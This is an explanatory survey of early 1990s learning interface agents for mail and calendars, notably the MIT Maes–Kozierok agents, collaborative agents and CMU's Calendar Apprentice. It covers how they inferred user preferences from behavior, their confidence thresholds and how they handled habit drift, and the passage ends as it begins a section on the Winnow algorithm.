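# What early learning interface agents showed about inferring a person's preferences from behavior

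## What it means to learn a person's preferences by watching

An *interface agent* is a program that watches a person use software and suggests or takes actions for that person. Researchers began building many such programs in the early 1990s, first for electronic mail and meeting calendars and later for web pages. Their model was the human personal assistant, who knows little about an employer at first and learns the employer's habits by working alongside them. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992), at the MIT Media Lab, planned for the person to do most of the scheduling at first and for the agent to take on more as its suggestions improved and the person came to trust them.

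The person on whose behalf an agent acts is the *principal*. The term also applies to today's *delegated agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a principal, often while the principal is busy with something else. Neither kind of agent is useful unless it finds out what the principal wants. In *Instructible agents*, Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) wrote that the central problem for agents inside ordinary software is "to infer what the user wants from observing the user's actions".

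A *stated wish* is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a rating, a survey or an interview. Stated wishes take effort to compose and leave things out, which is why one might infer preferences from behavior instead of asking. Lieberman and Maulsby illustrate this with an experiment in which a researcher behind a screen played a computer agent called Turvy. The task was to make headings for bibliography entries from the first author's surname and the year. Lieberman and Maulsby combined two participants into one dialogue, in which the person tells Turvy to take the last name before the colon. This works for the first entry, which has one author, but the second entry has two, so the name before the colon belongs to the wrong one. A few entries later, the surname is "van Lehn", and Turvy takes only the second word. The person knew what a first author's surname was but hadn't realized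 she would need to define it.

Behavior seems to offer a way around this, because people have to deal with their mail anyway and a program can record how they do it. *Implicit feedback* is behavior that a system treats as a sign of preference though the person did not mean it as one, such as a click, an edit or the time spent on a page. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the person gives the system on purpose, such as a rating or a thumbs-down. An *inferred preference* is one that the system concludes from the person's behavior. In the survey *Interface agents*, Middleton (2001) called watching the least intrusive way to learn about a user and generally the hardest. Watching provides examples of what the user wants only if we assume that people do what they want.

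### Rules, built-in knowledge and learning

A person might subscribe to a mailing list and move every message from it, unopened, into a folder. In the early 1990s, there were two established ways to make a program do this chore.

One way to sort messages from a mailing list was for the subscriber to write a rule that moved any message with the list's name in the "To" line to a particular folder. Some mail systems of the late 1980s already let people do this by filling in a form. Maes and Kozierok (1993) objected in *Learning Interface Agents* that rules demand too much of people, who have to notice that a rule would help, take the initiative to create it, express the knowledge in an abstract language, and update the rule as their working habits change.

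Spelling out preferences may be less of a burden than they supposed. Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1989), in *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?*, studied 13 people at a corporate research laboratory who had used one such mail system, the Information Lens, for at least three months. They had written 190 rules, about half of them for distribution lists, and none of them mentioned difficulty writing one, whether or not they could program. They were volunteers in a laboratory that had relied on electronic mail for over a decade, so they probably found rules easier to use than most people would. Even so, the study is evidence against the idea that only programmers can write rules.

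People who can write rules may still not notice that one would help. One user distrusted the system, refused for months to let any rule act on new mail, and ended up with more than 1,100 messages in the inbox. The user could have written two simple rules at any time but did so only to cover an absence, then kept them and said they "changed my life". Rules can also be as incomplete as any other instruction. Mackay and colleagues mention that a search for "AI" among the recipients picks out the lists on artificial intelligence and also the one on sailing.

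The other established way was for engineers to supply the knowledge in advance. *Intelligent Software* (Maes, 1995), written for general readers, gives the example of a mail agent. Engineers might program the agent with the facts that people can have assistants, that this user's assistant is George, that an assistant should know the boss's schedule, and that a message containing the word "meeting" may concern that schedule. The agent could then deduce that George should get a copy of such a message. For the mailing list, engineers would have to write down why people subscribe to lists and what it usually means when they leave the messages unopened.

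Maes and Kozierok thought that programming an agent's knowledge by hand took a huge amount of work, little of which would carry over to the next application. The knowledge was also fixed, so the agent could not adapt to a user's peculiarities or changing habits. They doubted that anyone could supply enough knowledge to make sense of everything people do, since people do not always behave rationally. Maes added that people may find it hard to trust an agent that somebody else has instructed. The objection about labor is weaker now, because current language models come with much general knowledge about mail and offices that no engineer typed in rule by rule. However, that knowledge does not cover the particular user.

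Maes and Kozierok proposed giving the agent minimal background knowledge and letting it "program itself". Their mail agent stored each situation together with what the user did in it. When a new message came, the agent looked for the most similar past cases. After the user had filed enough messages, it would offer to file new ones.

They expected this to work only under two conditions. Using the application has to involve a lot of repetitive behavior, because without regularities there is nothing to learn. The repetitive behavior also has to vary greatly between users. If everyone repeats the same thing, engineers can build it in once, and may well get better results that way.

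Handling mail appears to be both repetitive and different from person to person. Messages from a list arrive week after week and call for much the same treatment. In *Diversity in the Use of Electronic Mail*, Mackay (1988) interviewed 23 heavy users of mail at a research laboratory and found that their inboxes held from 10 to 1,350 messages. People in the same kind of job differed about as much as people in different ones, but Mackay thought they tended to cluster in a few styles.

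A person's behavior can meet both conditions even if the person is not glad of it. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems by default optimize or repeat existing behavior even when it runs counter to the person's needs. Their example is a student who has a chatbot do the homework but also wants to master the subject. The behavior is regular enough to learn from, but an assistant that learned to do the homework unprompted would make things worse.

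Learning also takes time. A rule for the mailing list works on the next message, but a learning agent first goes through a *cold start*, the period in which it has seen too little of a person to help. Middleton remarks that users are generally unwilling to put much time into training software before they see results. The agent later faces *drift*, a change over time in the person's habits or preferences, which makes old observations misleading. If the subscriber takes a new job and the list suddenly matters, every filing the agent has on record supports the wrong action. Kozierok and Maes advised limiting the size of the agent's memory, partly because old entries may reflect habits that have since changed. But a short memory also loses rare cases that still hold.

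### One habit, several preferences

The subscriber may file the list unread out of a liking for order, out of lack of interest, or with a plan to read the messages later. The log of actions looks the same in each case, but the subscriber would welcome different help. A person who likes order wants the filing done. A person with no interest would be better off leaving the list. A person who plans to read the messages needs a free hour or a digest, and would be annoyed if a program cancelled the subscription.

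Interviews have found people like all of these. Several of the users whom Mackay and colleagues interviewed had moved messages from low-priority lists into folders, then found that they never looked at them. Some learned about their own priorities from this and used it to decide which lists to drop. Others let the messages pile up and were content to have them out of the inbox. In Mackay's earlier interviews, one computer scientist read only a fraction of his new mail and kept the rest for "later", and another person wanted messages sorted only after reading them: "I'm afraid it will get sorted and I'll never look at it again."

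A larger survey suggests the same thing. Zhang, Ackerman and Karger (2015), in *Mailing Lists*, questioned 415 members of 30 lists, most of them connected with universities. Of those whose mail program filed the list automatically, 67 percent said they did not mind missing messages from it, and 13 percent said they did. The response rate was low, and Zhang and colleagues treat these results as indicative only. But if the figures are roughly right, a program that treated automatic filing as a sign of indifference would misjudge a fair number of people.

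One of their interviewees gave an explanation unrelated to preference. He had begun to skim a mailing list less after Gmail started sorting it into a separate tab, where he rarely looked, but he did not think he had lost interest. This is a problem for any agent that learns while it acts. If the agent files the list out of sight and then records that the subscriber never opens it, it is partly recording its own effect. People also adjust on purpose. Ho and Griffiths (2021) observe in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that people often change their behavior in response to a system, according to their best guess about how it works.

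Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, call this general difficulty an inversion problem. It arises whenever the real goal depends on a mental state that behavioral data do not measure directly, so the state has to be inferred from the behavior. They imagine a "smart" pantry that watches what its owners eat and is supposed to learn their preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. The pantry can record what they ate, but that record does not establish whether they would like to keep eating it. Such inference is hard even in small artificial settings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people may have false beliefs or biases, and a few observed actions then often fit more than one set of preferences.

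People's stated wishes can also misrepresent their preferences. The users who learned from an unread folder that they did not care about a list might well have said a month earlier that they did. Zhao and colleagues note that people often struggle to put their needs into words even when asked. Sometimes a person's habits and wishes conflict in a way that no amount of data will settle. Maes asked, without answering, whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or try to teach them better ones, and who would then define "better".

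### Three yardsticks

So there is more than one thing a researcher might measure when asking whether an agent has learned a person's preferences.

The simplest measure is how often the agent correctly predicts the person's next action. Kozierok and Maes wrote that an agent's suggestions become better, by which they meant "more often equal to what the user decides to do". Prediction is easy to measure because the person supplies the right answer by carrying on with the work. Two other quantities should be considered with it. *Confidence* is the system's own estimate of how likely its guess is to be right, and *coverage* is the share of situations in which it offers a guess. An agent can look very accurate if it guesses only when its confidence is high. If 100 messages arrive, and the agent guesses on 40 and is right on 36, its accuracy is 90 percent and its coverage is 40 percent, but the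 person still has to deal with the other 60 messages unaided.

A second test is whether the inferred preference agrees with the person's explicit judgement, which the researcher collects through a rating, survey or interview. This comes closer to measuring what the person wants, within the limits of what people can say about themselves. It also requires effort from the person, which the agent was supposed to save, so there is usually less of this kind of evidence.

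The remaining measure is whether the person accepts the agent's help, which means taking up its suggestions, leaving its automatic actions in place, and continuing to use it after the novelty has gone. Middleton regards a trial with real users as the best test of an interface agent's ability to help. But acceptance can also mislead, because people approve things without looking and reject good suggestions that come at a bad moment. Their *trust calibration* therefore matters, meaning how closely their reliance on an agent matches its actual reliability. Someone who hands over all their mail to an agent that is right half the time relies on it too much, while someone who checks every filing by an agent that errs once in a thousand relies on it too little and gets hardly any benefit.

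The mailing list example shows that an agent can predict a person's behavior correctly and still infer a preference that conflicts with what the person says they want. Suppose the agent has seen the subscriber file 200 messages from the list unopened. It predicts that the subscriber will do the same with the next one, and it is right. It also concludes that the subscriber has no interest in the list. When asked, though, the subscriber says that the list carries a job announcement every month or so, and that they stay on it for those announcements.

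Suppose the agent now does only what the subscriber has always done, moving each message to the folder on arrival. After a week, the subscriber switches it off. When moving the messages by hand, the subscriber had glanced at the subject lines and noticed the job announcements that way. Mackay and colleagues describe a similar case in their study. One user had a rule that deleted list mail but left the messages on the screen for a while with a line through them, and the user occasionally spotted one worth reading. A rule that removed the messages at once would have carried out the same action but been less useful, because the user would have had no chance to spot them.

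An agent could also predict a person's actions poorly and still be welcome. A weekly digest of job announcements might suit this subscriber well, but the subscriber has never made one, so an agent that only predicted the subscriber's next action would not produce it.

Prediction can still be useful. If a subscriber simply likes order, filing the next message is the help they want, and all three yardsticks give the same result. Much office work is probably of this kind. But the log alone doesn't show which kind of subscriber the agent has, and most of the early studies relied on the log.

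## The MIT mail and meeting agents

Maes and Kozierok wrote one general learning program and used it in two interface agents, a mail clerk and a calendar manager. The mail clerk learned which folder the user put each message in and which messages the user marked for a reply or a follow-up. The calendar manager learned how the user answered meeting invitations. Their 1993 paper describes the general design, and a companion paper by Kozierok and Maes describes the calendar manager in detail and reports its test results.

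### From stored cases to a guess

Both agents used *memory-based learning*, which matches new situations to similar past cases. The Calendar Apprentice, a program that a group at Carnegie Mellon University was developing at the same time, instead turned past cases into general rules. Kozierok and Maes thought that keeping the cases might give better predictions, because rules lose detail, but each prediction took more computing.

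The researchers chose by hand which features of a situation the agent stored along with the user's action. For mail, these included the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had read or answered the message. For meetings, they chose thirty-two features, covering the meeting itself, any meetings it clashed with, and the user's schedule for that day and week. The agent could not learn a habit that depended on anything else, so a user who turned down meetings after a bad night's sleep would have looked inconsistent.

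The agent also needed a measure of similarity, which it computed from the same records. It gave a feature a large weight if the feature's value in the new situation had usually occurred with one action. For example, the sender got a large weight when a message came from a colleague whose messages the user had always filed in the same folder, and a small weight if the user had spread that colleague's messages across many folders. The agent measured the distance between two values by how often they had occurred with the same action. Two senders whose messages always went into the same folder were therefore close together, even if they had nothing else in common. To get the distance between two situations, the agent multiplied the distance on each feature by that feature's weight and added the results.

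Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, work through an example of this for mail. The user files messages from David Fleming in a "David" folder and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in a "Hockey" folder. David Fleming then sends a message about the hockey pool. The weights are 0.90 for the sender, 0.88 for the subject, 0.08 for the copy line and 0.01 for the date. One earlier message from Fleming has the same copy line, so its distance from the new message is 0 on the sender and copy line, 0.98 on the subject and 0.90 on the date. The total weighted distance is 0.88 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.8714.

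After measuring the distance to every stored case, the agent held a vote among the closest N, where N was 5 in the calendar tests. Each case counted for the action that the user took in it, and closer cases counted for more:

score of an action = the sum of 1/d over those of the N closest cases in which the user took that action

Here d is the distance from the new situation to the stored one. In the hockey example, the four closest messages are two from the David folder, at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, and two from the Hockey folder, at 0.9086 and 0.9090. The David folder scores 2.272 and the Hockey folder 2.201, so the agent picks David.

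### Confidence

The agent attached a confidence to each guess. Kozierok and Maes calculated it as follows:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n/N)

- d₁ is the distance to the closest case in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of nearby cases with that action.
- d₂ is the distance to the closest case in which the user did anything else, and n₂ is the number of nearby cases of that kind, or 1 if there are none.
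- n is the total number of nearby cases. A case is "nearby" if it is among the N closest and also within a fixed maximum distance, which was 12.0 in the calendar tests.

The first part of the formula is large when the predicted action has more and closer cases supporting it than the alternatives do. The second part is small when the agent has few cases that resemble the new situation at all. If the result is negative, the agent uses zero. Both papers print the inequality in the condition for a negative result the wrong way round. This seems to be a slip, because as printed, close matches would lower the confidence.

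Suppose an invitation arrives and the five closest cases are four meetings the user accepted, at distances of 2, 3, 4 and 4, and one the user declined, at a distance of 5. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4, or about 1.33, and declining scores 1/5, or 0.2, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. In the confidence formula, d₁/n₁ is 2/4 and d₂/n₂ is 5/1, so the first part is 1 − 0.5/5, or 0.9. All five cases are within the maximum distance, so the second part is 1 and the confidence is 0.9.

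Confidence depends on the distances of the cases as well as the number that agree. If the four accepted meetings were all at a distance of 4 and the declined one at a distance of 2, the agent would still predict acceptance, by a score of 1 to 0.5, but its confidence would be only 0.5. If the five cases were two acceptances and three other responses, each different from the others, and all five were equally far away, the agent would still predict acceptance, but with a confidence of zero.

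Suppose the user has just installed the agent, and it has stored a single case, an accepted meeting. It predicts acceptance, the only action it has seen. With no case of any other action, d₂ has no value, so the agent sets the first part of the formula to 1. But only one of a possible five cases is nearby, so the second part is 1/5 and the confidence is 0.2. Confidence is therefore low at a cold start. The result is the same however closely the new invitation resembles the old one, as long as the distance between them is under the maximum.

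This protection does not last long. If a user happens to accept the first five invitations, and all five are within the maximum distance of the sixth, the same arithmetic makes the agent predict another acceptance with a confidence of 1, though it has hardly learned anything.

An agent can also have low confidence because two of the user's well-established habits conflict. In the hockey example, the formula gives about 0.04 if those four messages are the only neighbors, even though the agent has plenty of experience with both David Fleming and the hockey pool. Fleming and Cohen pointed out that the MIT mail agent would probably do nothing here, leaving the user to notice and file the message. They proposed that the agent should instead ask the user if the question seemed worth the interruption, and otherwise put the question in a "question box" for the user to open at leisure. The agent could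 then use the answer to suggest a rule, such as filing every message about the hockey pool in the Hockey folder.

The agent calculates its confidence from distances and counts of cases, not from how its earlier guesses turned out. A confidence of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Kozierok and Maes had to test whether high confidence went with correct guesses.

### Two thresholds and a growing trust

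The user set two confidence thresholds that determined what the agent did with a guess. If its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered the guess as a suggestion. If it was above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent carried out the action without asking and added it to a report that the user could read at any time. With a tell-me threshold of 0.3 and a do-it threshold of 0.8, the agent in the examples above would accept the first invitation on its own, suggest accepting the second, and suggest nothing for the one that arrived when it had only one stored case. When the agent made no suggestion, a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen looked unsure, and the user could still call up the guess.

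The user could set different thresholds for different actions. Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. Kozierok and Maes also mentioned letting the agent act alone only if the meeting was at least a certain time away, which would presumably leave the user time to undo a mistake. A user who raised the tell-me threshold would get fewer suggestions, but a larger share of them would be right, provided the agent was right more often when it was more confident.

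Maes and Kozierok saw an advantage in an agent that starts out knowing little. They agreed with Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who later debated Maes in public about interface agents, that a very capable and independent agent would leave people feeling that they had lost control and understanding. If the agent's abilities grow gradually, the user has time to learn how it makes decisions. As it becomes more competent, the user can trust it more and hand over more work by lowering the do-it threshold. The agent could also explain a guess by pointing to the past situations it was based on, which the user would recognize.

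The argument seems right about the first weeks. While the agent only makes suggestions, the user checks each one and sees how often it is wrong. Once the agent acts alone, the user sees its mistakes only by reading the report or happening to notice the consequences. If the user's habits then change, trust that was once justified could be too high within a few months, and nothing in the design would lower it automatically.

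Maes and Kozierok relied on the user to deal with this. They planned to show users a graph of the agent's right and wrong guesses, and its confidence in each, to help them choose thresholds. Fleming and Cohen thought this asked too much of users and proposed that the agent track its own record and suggest when to change a threshold. They also found the explanations too thin. Their agent would tell the user that 95 percent of past messages from David Fleming went in the David folder, instead of pointing to similar messages.

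### What the user could tell the agent

The agents learned from feedback as well as from watching the user. When the user ignored a suggestion and did something else, the agent stored what the user had done. Maes and Kozierok treated even small departures as feedback, such as reading messages in a different order than the agent had listed them. The user could also review the report of automatic actions and tell the agent not to repeat one.

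Kozierok and Maes also had the agent learn from accepted suggestions, which they treated exactly like actions the user had chosen without help. This is reasonable if people consider each suggestion before they accept it. But if a busy user clicks "yes" without thinking when the agent suggests accepting an invitation, the agent stores its own guess as an example of the user's behavior. That makes it more likely to suggest accepting similar invitations.

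The calendar manager also kept a rating of how important the user considered each colleague and each meeting topic. Every rating started at neutral, and the user could edit it directly. After a wrong guess, the agent explained why it had made that guess and asked the user whether it had given too much or too little importance to, for example, the person who called the meeting. If the agent expected the user to decline, but the user accepted because of who called the meeting, the agent raised that person's rating by a small constant multiplied by how much more positive the actual response was than the predicted one. Moving another meeting to make room counted as very positive, accepting as moderately positive, asking for a different time as moderately negative, and declining as very negative.

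These ratings were the closest the agents came to collecting stated wishes. Through them, users told the agent something about why they acted, as well as showing it what to do. But users could give only the reasons on offer, so a person who declined a meeting because they were tired of meetings had no rating to adjust.

Users could also teach the agent with made-up examples. To have all mail from one person filed in a certain folder, the user created a message with only the sender filled in and dragged it there. The agent stored this as a case whose other features matched anything. The subscriber in the previous section, who files a mailing list unread, could have taught the agent this habit in a few seconds instead of waiting for it to learn from repeated examples.

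Giving the agent a made-up example was close to writing a rule, but it avoided the abstract language that Maes and Kozierok disliked. It was not quite as dependable as a rule, because other examples could outweigh it. Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much a made-up example should count compared with a real one. Fleming and Cohen wanted a separate list of firm rules that the agent would consult before doing any learning. They argued that people could inspect such a list and would understand and trust the agent better as a result.

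The agents guarded against drift mainly by deleting the oldest case whenever their limited memory was full. Kozierok and Maes wanted to find out whether letting old cases fade gradually would work better, and to let users warn the agent that some of their recent behavior would soon stop being a good guide. They noted that university timetables change often, and people's preferred meeting times change with them, but more general preferences are less likely to change. A student who declines meetings on Tuesday mornings because of a class will stop when the term ends, while a student who hates mornings will keep declining them. The agent may have identical records for both students, and deleting the oldest cases does not help it tell them apart.

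### Seven agents and their simulated users

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar manager on simulated people so they could run through several months of meetings quickly. They imagined a research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a regular schedule and preferred meeting times, and decided who would need to meet whom and how often. They based most of the characters on real people but invented a few to add variety, because several of the real people had very similar preferences. That similarity is a minor concern for the method, which is worthwhile only where people's habits differ.

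Kozierok and Maes then wrote a series of meeting requests and chose responses to fit the characteristics they had given each person. They presented the requests to the agents one after another and recorded each agent's predictions and its confidence in them. They plotted the results for seven agents, leaving out each agent's first five predictions because these were "essentially random".

All seven agents learned to make mostly correct predictions. Most of the correct predictions had high confidence, and almost all of the wrong ones had low confidence. This relationship matters more for delegation than accuracy alone, because confidence thresholds are useful only if the agent tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The graph for one representative agent covers about 50 predictions and shows wrong ones becoming rarer and less confident over time. The papers don't report accuracy percentages or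 how many predictions would have cleared a given threshold.

Two of the agents served the users with the most complicated and idiosyncratic habits, and another served the user with the simplest. One user had fairly unusual preferences but also disliked scheduling regular weekly meetings, so that user's agent saw many separate but similar requests and could more easily find out which features mattered. The agents whose users had complicated but consistent habits improved fairly steadily.

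The test also included a step in which a prediction served directly as a measure of preference. To find a time for a group meeting, the agent of the person calling it asked the other agents to rate each time when everyone was free. Each agent imagined that its user had received an invitation for that time, predicted the response, and turned the prediction into a score. The more positive the predicted response and the stronger the prediction, the higher the score, which the agent then put on a scale from 0 to 100. The initiating agent combined the scores like this:

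convenience of a time = the sum, over all participants, of the person's score for that time × the person's total importance

A person's total importance was the sum of the ratings that the other participants' agents gave them. Each rating could range from −100 to +100, so if someone's total was negative, the formula would treat that person's preferred times as inconvenient.

Kozierok and Maes twice asked the agents to find a meeting time for the whole group, about one third and two thirds of the way through the study. The first meeting time suited everyone. The second was acceptable to everyone but less convenient for two people, and a check by hand showed that no available time would have suited them better.

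These are good results for the learning method, but they could not show a gap between what people do and what they want. Kozierok and Maes decided what each simulated person preferred and then wrote responses to match, so nobody accepted an unwanted meeting out of politeness. An agent that predicted the responses correctly had therefore captured the preferences too.

Maes and Kozierok thought that real users' inconsistencies would probably make the agents take longer to reach such results, but they were confident that the method could cope. They had begun testing the calendar manager on people in their own office and were about to do the same with the mail clerk. They planned to observe and interview these users over time, which might have shown whether the agents' guesses matched what people said they wanted. Neither paper reports results from real users or compares inferred preferences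 with stated wishes. Users' corrections and ratings were used to train the agents rather than to evaluate them.

### Asking other people's agents

A person may receive 30 messages a day but only a few meeting invitations a week, so a calendar agent can take months to encounter as many cases as a mail agent does in a day or two. *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) proposed that a new agent, with no experience of its user, draw on other people's agents, which may have already encountered many similar situations. When the new agent could not make a confident guess, it would send them a description of the situation and request predictions of what their users would do.

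Each agent that answered sent back a predicted action and its confidence in that prediction. For each of these other agents, the new agent kept a trust value between 0 and 1, which estimated how likely that agent's predictions were to match the actions of the new agent's user. After the user acted, the new agent raised the trust value of every agent that had been right and lowered that of every agent that had been wrong. The change was larger if the other agent had reported high confidence.

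The new agent kept separate trust values for different kinds of situation. A colleague's agent might be excellent for messages from one mailing list but useless for everything else. The new agent could test agents it had never consulted by sending them old situations for which it had a record of what its user had done. It could also request recommendations for other agents from those it trusted.

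When the answers disagreed, the new agent multiplied each agent's confidence by its trust value, added the products for each action, and chose the action with the highest sum. It then adopted the confidence of the most confident agent that had suggested this action. That last step looks risky. Suppose one agent with a trust value of 0.9 suggests filing a message, with a confidence of 0.5, and two agents with trust values of 0.3 suggest deleting it, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Filing gets 0.45 and deleting gets 0.27 + 0.24, or 0.51. The new agent would choose to delete the message, with a confidence of 0.9, even though both agents that suggested this have low trust values. Lashkari, Metral and Maes were looking into better ways to combine the answers.

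The researchers tried the system on the real mail of two graduate students in their group, whom they called Calvin and Hobbes. Each student had about 100 messages from a three-day period. Hobbes's agent already had experience, while Calvin's started with none. Both students moved messages from a music mailing list called "bpm" into a folder to read later, and deleted messages from other lists after reading them. After reading messages addressed to them personally, Hobbes deleted his and Calvin filed his.

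Working alone, Calvin's agent needed about 40 examples, or a little over a day's worth of mail, before it consistently had suggestions to offer. But Lashkari, Metral and Maes had set the tell-me threshold very low, at 0.1, so a user who wanted only confident suggestions would have waited longer. The agent made several mistakes early on and several more near the end, when a new pattern appeared in Calvin's behavior. With help from Hobbes's agent, it made accurate and confident predictions as soon as Calvin switched it on, and it was always more confident in correct suggestions than it had been alone.

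This is evidence that borrowed experience can shorten a cold start, but it comes from one pair of people who worked in the same group, subscribed to the same music list and treated its messages the same way. The published results do not include a case with several agents to choose from, so they do not show how well an agent would learn which ones to trust. Lashkari, Metral and Maes mention that several people were using the agent on their actual mail, but their results cover confidence and correct predictions, not whether those people were satisfied.

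This remedy also conflicts somewhat with the reason for building learning agents, which was that people's habits differ. Another person's agent is useful only where habits are alike. The separate trust values for different kinds of mail partly resolve this, since Calvin's agent could follow Hobbes's on the music list and learn to disregard it on personal messages. Until it had learned that, however, its best guess about what Calvin wanted would be what Hobbes usually did. Even on the music list, every prediction would still have been correct if the two students had filed the messages for different reasons, as they might have.

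## The Calendar Apprentice and its successor PTIME

The MIT researchers tested their calendar manager on simulated people, but the Carnegie Mellon group behind the Calendar Apprentice (CAP) used the real calendars of two faculty members and kept records long enough to see habits form and change. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) reports the results. User A was Tom Mitchell, whose calendar supplied 1,685 meetings over two years, and user B's calendar supplied 554.

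### How CAP turned meetings into rules

For each new meeting, CAP suggested a location, duration, day of the week and start time as defaults that the person could accept or replace. Either way, CAP stored the final entry as a training example, together with the facts it had about the meeting. *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) reproduces one of these examples from Mitchell's calendar. The meeting was outside lunchtime with one attendee, a computer science faculty member who was not in Mitchell's group, and the example includes the room that CAP should have predicted.

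Each night, CAP built decision trees from the latest 180 examples. A decision tree sorts examples by one feature at a time. A tree for duration might first separate meetings with one attendee from larger meetings, then divide the one-person meetings according to whether the attendee is a graduate student. The learning program picks the features that leave each group as uniform in duration as possible. Each path through the finished tree can then become a rule, for example:

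*If there is one attendee, and the attendee is a graduate student, then the duration is 60 minutes.*

CAP simplified these rules, added them to the ones it had kept from earlier nights, and ranked them all by how well they had performed. For example, if the rule above had matched the person's entry in 30 of the 40 meetings it applied to, or 75 percent, CAP would rank it above a rule that had matched 20 out of 40.

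A rule like this is easier to read than the MIT agents' weighted distances, and the person can see at once if it is wrong. But like the MIT agents' stored cases, it records what the person did but not why.

### What an exact match measures

Mitchell and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct only if it exactly matched what the person ended up entering. By that standard, CAP was right 47 percent of the time on average. A program that always suggested the most common value would have been right 24 percent of the time, so CAP had learned something about its users. Its accuracy ranged from 69 percent for the duration of user B's meetings to 31 percent for their start times.

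Counting exact matches can understate how well a program has learned someone's preferences. If a professor is free at 10, 11 and 2 o'clock, likes all three times equally, and picks one at random, an agent with a perfect model of those preferences would still match the choice only a third of the time. User B's 31 percent could therefore come from poor learning, or from fairly good learning about a person with several acceptable times. Durations probably allow fewer equally good answers, which may partly explain why CAP did better on them.

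The way CAP presented its suggestions could have the opposite effect. If the same professor finds 11 o'clock already in the form, leaving it is easiest. If the professor always does so, the agent's score rises from 33 to 100 percent even though the agent has learned nothing new. CAP would also store 11 o'clock as a new example of the professor's choices, much as the MIT agents learned from suggestions their users accepted.

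To estimate the first effect, Mitchell and colleagues would have had to ask people which other times would have suited them. They could have estimated the second by hiding the defaults for a random sample of meetings and comparing the scores. The 47 percent figure measures how often CAP correctly predicted an entry that CAP may have influenced, so it doesn't estimate either effect.

### When the semester ends

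CAP's accuracy fell at semester boundaries and then recovered. Drift is unusually easy to see at a university because many habits change in the same week.

Mitchell and colleagues found that CAP took one to two months to learn a set of habits, which then held for about four months. Those two periods determine how much use a learning agent can be. Call the learning time L and the time for which habits hold H. If the agent gives poor advice until it has learned the new habits and good advice from then on, then

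share of time with good advice = (H − L)/H = 1 − L/H

With H at four months, an agent that learns in one month gives good advice 75 percent of the time, and one that learns in two months does so 50 percent of the time. If learning takes four months, the agent becomes competent just as its knowledge goes out of date. So L has to be less than H, preferably much less. The formula underestimates CAP in one respect, because some habits survived each boundary, so its advice never became worthless.

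CAP's limit of 180 examples fits these figures. Mitchell's calendar gained about 16 meetings a week, so 180 meetings covered about 11 weeks. Five or six weeks into a new semester, half of the examples would come from that semester. After that, most of them would reflect the new habits.

A limit that suits one calendar can be wrong for another. Someone with eight meetings a week would need more than five months to accumulate 180, so their agent would always be learning partly from a semester that had ended. A limit of 30 would drop old meetings much sooner, but 30 meetings might include only one with a visiting funder, or none. CAP's designers chose 180 by trying different values.

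The condition also applies to each habit separately. If an agent needs five examples of a meeting to predict it reliably, a weekly meeting takes five weeks to learn and a monthly one takes five months, by which time the semester is over. So an agent can keep up with the most common parts of a person's schedule but never learn the rarer ones.

### Fewer suggestions, more of them right

CAP's rules varied widely in accuracy, which its average accuracy does not show. In one set of 52 rules, the best rule applied to 33 percent of meetings and was right in 95 percent of those cases. The full set covered nearly 100 percent of meetings, with 67 percent accuracy.

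Almost all the reliable knowledge in this set of 52 rules was in the best one. For 100 meetings, that rule alone would produce 33 suggestions, about 31 of them right. All 52 rules together would produce about 100 suggestions, 67 of them right. The other 51 rules therefore add 67 suggestions, of which about 36, or a little over half, are right.

User A's results show the same trade-off. As Mitchell and colleagues restricted CAP to better rules, its coverage fell from 99 to 32 percent of meetings and its accuracy rose from 52 to 79 percent.

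| For every 100 of user A's meetings | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all rules | 51 | 48 | 1 |
| Only the better rules | 25 | 7 | 68 |

The restriction removes 41 wrong suggestions and 26 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong suggestion does. When the suggestion is a default in a form, a person who sees a wrong room types the right one, as they would have with an empty box, so the higher coverage is probably better, provided the person reads the defaults. If the agent books the meeting itself, a wrong room may send a visitor across the campus, and even the 79 percent accuracy looks poor.

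Mitchell and colleagues kept CAP as an adviser, and its accuracy supports that choice. To book a meeting on its own, CAP would have had to get every detail right. For user A, by Blum's figures, it was right on 64 percent of locations, 63 percent of durations, 50 percent of days and 34 percent of start times. If the errors were independent, all four would be right for about 7 percent of meetings. They probably weren't independent, but the share could not have exceeded 34 percent. The start-time figure also overstates how well CAP would have done alone, because CAP used the day of the week to predict the time. Working alone, it would have had to use its own prediction of the day, which was wrong half the time.

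A "do-it" threshold like the one in the MIT agents could have limited automatic bookings to the safest cases. The best of the 52 rules might have qualified, but it would still have been wrong about one time in 20, and it covered only one detail of a meeting.

Maes and Kozierok had asked for work that was repetitive and differed between people. CAP's record suggests four further conditions for a task that suits a learning assistant:

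- Imperfect advice has to be worth having. CAP could be wrong half the time and still save some typing, because correcting a default took little effort.
- The work itself has to supply the right answers. People entered their meetings anyway, so CAP got its examples without asking for them.
- The agent has to be able to observe whatever the decision depends on. CAP had the attendees' positions and departments, but it could not know that a professor was keeping Thursday free to write.
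- Habits have to last longer than the agent takes to learn them.

Calendar entry meets the first two conditions well, and it meets the fourth for common meetings. It meets the third least well, and more data of the same kind would not fix that.

### A faster learner on the same calendars

CAP's group published its data, and Blum used it to test two other learning methods. The better one was a version of Winnow, an algorithm that the computer scientist Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. Winnow's results show how much of CAP's error came from its learning method rather than from irregular behavior by users.

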